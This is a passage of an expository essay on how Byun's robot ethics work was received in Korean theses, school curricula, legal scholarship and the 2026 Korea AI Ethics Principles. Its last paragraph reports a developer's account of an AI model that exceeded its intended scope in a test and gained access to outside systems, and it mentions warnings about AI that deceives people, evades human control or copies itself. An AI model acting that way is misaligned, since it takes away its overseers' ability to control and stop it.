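This affects the 2013 theory paper's criticism of case-by-case ethics. The PhilArchive page for Song's civic ethics paper credits the theory paper to Byun and Song. They were right that a rule drawn from one kind of robot may fail for another, but that is also a reason to keep studying the kinds separately. In *소셜 돌봄 로봇(SCR)의 돌봄 윤리*, a review of 16 papers on care ethics and social care robots, Kim Jun-hyuk argues that robot principles imposed from above miss the dependence and personal context specific to care. Kim concludes that these robots should be used to support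 existing care relationships, not to cut costs or replace workers.

Byun's principle of human dignity is compatible with Kim's conclusion, but applying it requires knowing what the robot does and to whom. A surgeon can respect a patient's dignity by explaining the robot's risks and price and asking for consent. An explanation may do little to protect the dignity of a care-home resident with dementia, who could agree in the morning that the robot is a machine and talk to it as a friend that afternoon.

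## Reception in Korean scholarship, schools and policy

Dignity, responsibility and robot autonomy were common subjects by the late 2010s, so Korean writers who share Byun's concerns did not necessarily get them from Byun. Judging Byun's influence therefore requires distinguishing between publications that discuss Byun's work, those that only list it in a bibliography, and those that just deal with the same theme.

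No reviews, prizes or citation counts for *로봇윤리란 무엇인가* have been found. The best evidence of discussion is Ji's thesis of February 2020, which uses the book's definition and criticises another of Byun's works. Kim Do-yoon's thesis from the same year reprints the book's table of questions. At least one Korean bibliography on AI ethics, from 2021 or later, lists four papers that Byun wrote or co-wrote between 2016 and 2020, but not the book.

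### What Ji kept and changed

Ji reduced the three levels of robot ethics to two: the "ethics of humans" (인간의 윤리), which combines applied ethics and engineering ethics, and the "ethics of robots" (로봇의 윤리), the rules that robots follow. Ji defined robot ethics as the ethics that humans and robots must keep to live together. This definition makes robot ethics a set of duties, some of which belong to robots, whereas Byun and Song treated it as research into problems between people and robots.

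This makes the subject easier to teach, since pupils can ask whether any rule applies to a person or a machine. But the "ethics of robots" in today's machines is code that people write, and a pupil who classifies it as the robot's could easily forget that a programmer wrote it.

Ji used fewer of the book's categories, too. The part of the thesis on engineering ethics has sections for engineers, makers and users, but none for the managers whom Byun and Song included in their definition. Of the five ethical theories in the book's table, Ji examined only deontology and utilitarianism, as the most representative. Ji did not treat the ethics of responsibility as a separate theory, but included responsibility as one of four main issues.

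Those issues came from Ji's comparison of eight sets of principles, all issued by institutions, including South Korea's industry ministry, Microsoft and Kakao. Privacy, transparency, human dignity and responsibility came up most often, in that order. Ji considered dignity the most important because most of the sets put it first. Byun's four principles of 2018 are not among the eight, which may be because Ji left out proposals by individual scholars.

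Ji paid more attention to Byun and Song's views on the moral status of robots. According to Ji, who cites pages 20 to 22 of the book, they thought a robot without free will could still have "delegated" autonomy and so appear to act and choose. They also expected that a robot able to reason about ethics could learn new moral rules, develop a moral sense and build its own ethical system. Such a robot would be much more than the instrument Byun described in 2018.

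Ji contrasted their view with those of several sceptics, including Park Chan-guk, who draws on Heidegger. Park argues that humans, unlike programmed machines, worry about how they should live. Ji mostly agreed with the sceptics and concluded that robots still had a lower moral status than humans, but did not rule out a change as the technology improved. Some of Ji's evidence was weak, such as the claim that robots could not easily tell dogs from cats, which software could do years before 2020. Park's argument has aged better because it does not depend on such skills.

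### Teaching robot ethics

Ji's main criticism of Byun is about education. Ji faulted a group of earlier studies for urging schools to teach robot ethics without first defining such teaching or working out what it should contain. These include the 2014 paper by Byun and colleagues, which presented robot ethics as part of engineering ethics education, and a 2017 paper by Song, evidently the one on civic ethics.

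The criticism is too broad to fit at least one of the studies, since by Ji's own description Park Ju-hyeon and colleagues (2018) had developed robot ethics content for primary school pupils. The criticism may be fairer to the 2014 paper, but engineering ethics is mainly a subject for future engineers, and an argument for teaching it need not include a plan for schools.

Ji's own plan starts by defining robot ethics education as education that explores and reflects on humans and robots so that they can coexist. It has two goals:

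| Goal | Area of content | What pupils study |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical reflection on humans and robots | What humans and robots are | The moral status of AI robots; human and robot identity |
| Ethical solutions to problems with robots | Moral thinking and judgement | Human dignity, privacy and transparency |
| Ethical solutions to problems with robots | Moral responsibility | The duties that come with a role; citizenship in matters of science and technology |

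Ji illustrates the duties of a role with a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university. About fifty robot researchers announced the boycott because they believed that KAIST was developing killer robots. They called it off after the university stated that it would not do research that violated human dignity, including research on autonomous weapons. Their suspicion turned out to be a misunderstanding, but Ji thinks the researchers showed how experts should watch over the effects of their field.

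People who will never build a robot share this duty as citizens. Ji argues that they should have a say because technology affects them and their taxes pay for much of the research. They may also notice problems that experts miss. A family that lives with a care robot, for instance, may see signs of dependence that never appeared in the laboratory.

Ji found that South Korea's 2015 moral education curriculum did not mention robots directly, though some of its aims were relevant. Practical arts classes covered robot technology but not robot ethics as such. Ji therefore proposed teaching robot ethics within existing topics and adding new topics to middle school ethics and the high school course "Life and Ethics" (생활과 윤리). The proposed lessons use projects, science fiction films and debates on moral dilemmas.

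Byun and Song's book only partly answers Ji's criticism. Its proposal for moral education concerns teaching with robots that help pupils, rather than teaching about robots. The table of questions is more useful, because a class could debate, for example, whether a company should build the most profitable robot or the one that does most for human happiness. But a teacher would still need to know what pupils of a given age should learn from the debate, and how to tell whether they had learned it.

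Byun returned to education in September 2020, seven months after Ji's thesis, with *A Study on the Necessity of AI Ethics Education* in the *Korean Journal of Elementary Education*. The title moves from robots to AI and repeats the emphasis on necessity that Ji had criticised. It is unclear from the title whether the paper also defines what to teach and so answers Ji's criticism.

The content of AI ethics teaching in Korean schools was still undecided in 2026. Song Yun-seop (2026) reported in *딥페이크 가해자 10명 중 6명이 '10대'…정부, AI윤리교육 만든다*, an article for the newspaper 전자신문, that the Korea Foundation for the Advancement of Science and Creativity had begun studying what primary and secondary schools should teach about AI ethics. The researchers planned to examine pupils' and teachers' experience with AI by the end of the year and look for teaching that would fit the existing curriculum.

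This is close to the task Ji set in 2020, but the immediate worry was now deepfakes. According to the headline of Song Yun-seop's report, six in ten deepfake offenders are teenagers. Ji's lessons on dignity, privacy and responsibility would apply more easily to this problem than lessons on the moral status of robots, which would do little to help a pupil whose classmates had faked a sexual image of her.

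### Robot ethics, robot law and AI ethics

Two Korean papers discuss the boundaries of robot ethics, which affect how much Byun's principles can be expected to do. Neither abstract mentions Byun, so the comparisons below are not evidence of influence.

Kim Gunoo (2017), in *로봇윤리 vs. 로봇법학*, asked whether robot law needs robot ethics first, and whether either could replace the other. Kim concluded that they go "apart and together". When people disagree about an ethical problem but the law is fairly settled, legal rules can provide a way around the disagreement. When the law is unclear, ethics can help to justify one legal solution and exclude another. In some cases each can work without the other.

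Kim's main example was accidents with self-driving cars. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian and ethicists can't agree whether it should have swerved towards a wall. Under a law that makes the manufacturer pay, the pedestrian would still receive compensation. If the law could be read in two ways, and one left the pedestrian with nothing, an ethical argument about fairness could be a reason to choose the other.

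Kim Gunoo holds that shared ethical principles can support robot law, as Byun and Song hoped, but that lawmakers don't always have to wait for them. This helps with a gap in Byun's 2018 guideline, which doesn't settle which person should answer for harm. Lawmakers could settle that with a liability rule, without a complete ethical theory, but designers could not use the rule to determine whether a car ought to have swerved.

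In the other paper, *인공지능 윤리와 로봇 윤리, 차이와 연속성* (2020), Heo Yu-seon, Lee Yeon-hui and Shim Ji-won examine the relation between robot ethics and AI ethics. They note that writers usually treat robot ethics as an early stage of AI ethics, and sometimes don't distinguish the two. They found the two fields linked and mixed in publications from 2016 to 2018. In their account, the issues merged as robots became autonomous systems. They argue for an "ethics for everyone" based on human responsibility.

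Byun's term "AI robot" dates from 2018. It suits Byun's example, the self-driving car, but much AI has no body to carry out its decisions. Hwang and Park (2020), in *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, describe one such system, a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. It had learned from ten years of the company's hiring data and marked down CVs containing words such as "women". Amazon tried to correct it but gave up the project in 2018.

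A rejected applicant could reasonably complain that the system had violated her dignity, though nothing in this case resembles a robot. Byun's basic values apply to the system, but the term "AI robot" does not. Ji ran into the same difficulty by calling Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was only software, an AI robot. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours because users had taught it to praise Hitler. It would be simpler to say that some ethical rules apply to all AI, and that machines that can lift, cut or run into people need further rules about physical safety.

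### The government's principles of 2026

South Korean policy also moved from robots to AI. Hwang and Park counted seven Korean charters and guidelines on AI ethics by 2020, beginning with the industry ministry's draft robot charter of 2007. They thought these documents did too little about job losses from AI. They also doubted that the provisions on lethal weapons would work while military powers were competing to build such weapons.

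The science ministry issued AI ethics standards in 2020, and the government replaced them on 21 August 2026 with *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), the Korea AI Ethics Principles. The developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), in *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'*, describes the new text as a complete rewrite of the 2020 standards. The AI Basic Act required the government to produce the principles. They are not legally binding, but ethical codes for particular fields are supposed to build on them.

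The principles set out three values: human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. Byun's 2018 paper had put human dignity and the common good of humanity first. The third resembles the 2013 theory paper's concern for future generations, since the government wants present and future generations to share the benefits of AI.

The similarity is weak evidence that Byun influenced the government. The Robot Basic Act bill of 2017, sponsored chiefly by the legislator Park Young-sun, had already included both dignity and the common good, and Ji does not name Byun as a source of that bill. The 2026 principles appear under the joint name of the ministries concerned, which gives no reason to credit Byun with them either. The government also adopts Kant's demand that people be treated as ends, but any drafter could have used it without relying on Byun.

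The two differ more clearly in how they deal with conflicts. The government declined to rank its values or principles in advance and asked those involved to find a balance in each case. Byun placed dignity and the common good above the robot's value as an instrument, but Byun's abstract does not rank those two against each other. The government also describes AI as a means of supporting human judgement. In practice, both would protect a person's dignity against a machine's usefulness, but neither gives a ready answer when one person's dignity conflicts with the good of many.

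Byun and colleagues defined the common good themselves in 2017, whereas the government leaves it to the members of society to decide together what their common interest is. The government's approach is more democratic, but engineers with product deadlines can't wait for a public debate.

The 2026 text is more specific about who should do what, assigning duties under each principle to suppliers, users, and government and society. Suppliers must record important decisions and make clear who is responsible for them, and users may not shift their responsibility onto the AI. This division of duties is closer to the list of people in Byun and Song's 2015 definition than to Byun's 2018 guideline, which focused on the robot's status.

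The government also defines a group missing from the 2015 list, people affected by an AI system (영향받는 자). For example, a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car or a guest filmed by someone else's home robot has not designed, made, managed or used the system. Under the 2026 principles, such people should be able to learn that AI is in use and get prompt redress if it harms them. Byun's principle of dignity would also protect them, but a designer thinking about customers is less likely to overlook them if they are named.

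The new text complicates the idea of semi-autonomy, in which a robot acts within bounds people have set. According to PyTorchKR, the government's background note mentions a developer's report that an AI model exceeded its intended scope during a performance test and gained access to outside systems. The principles therefore require suppliers to limit what an AI system may access and to be able to detect and respond when it exceeds those limits. They also warn of AI that might deceive people, evade human control or copy itself. People are still responsible for such a system if it is considered an instrument, but they also need a way to stop it.
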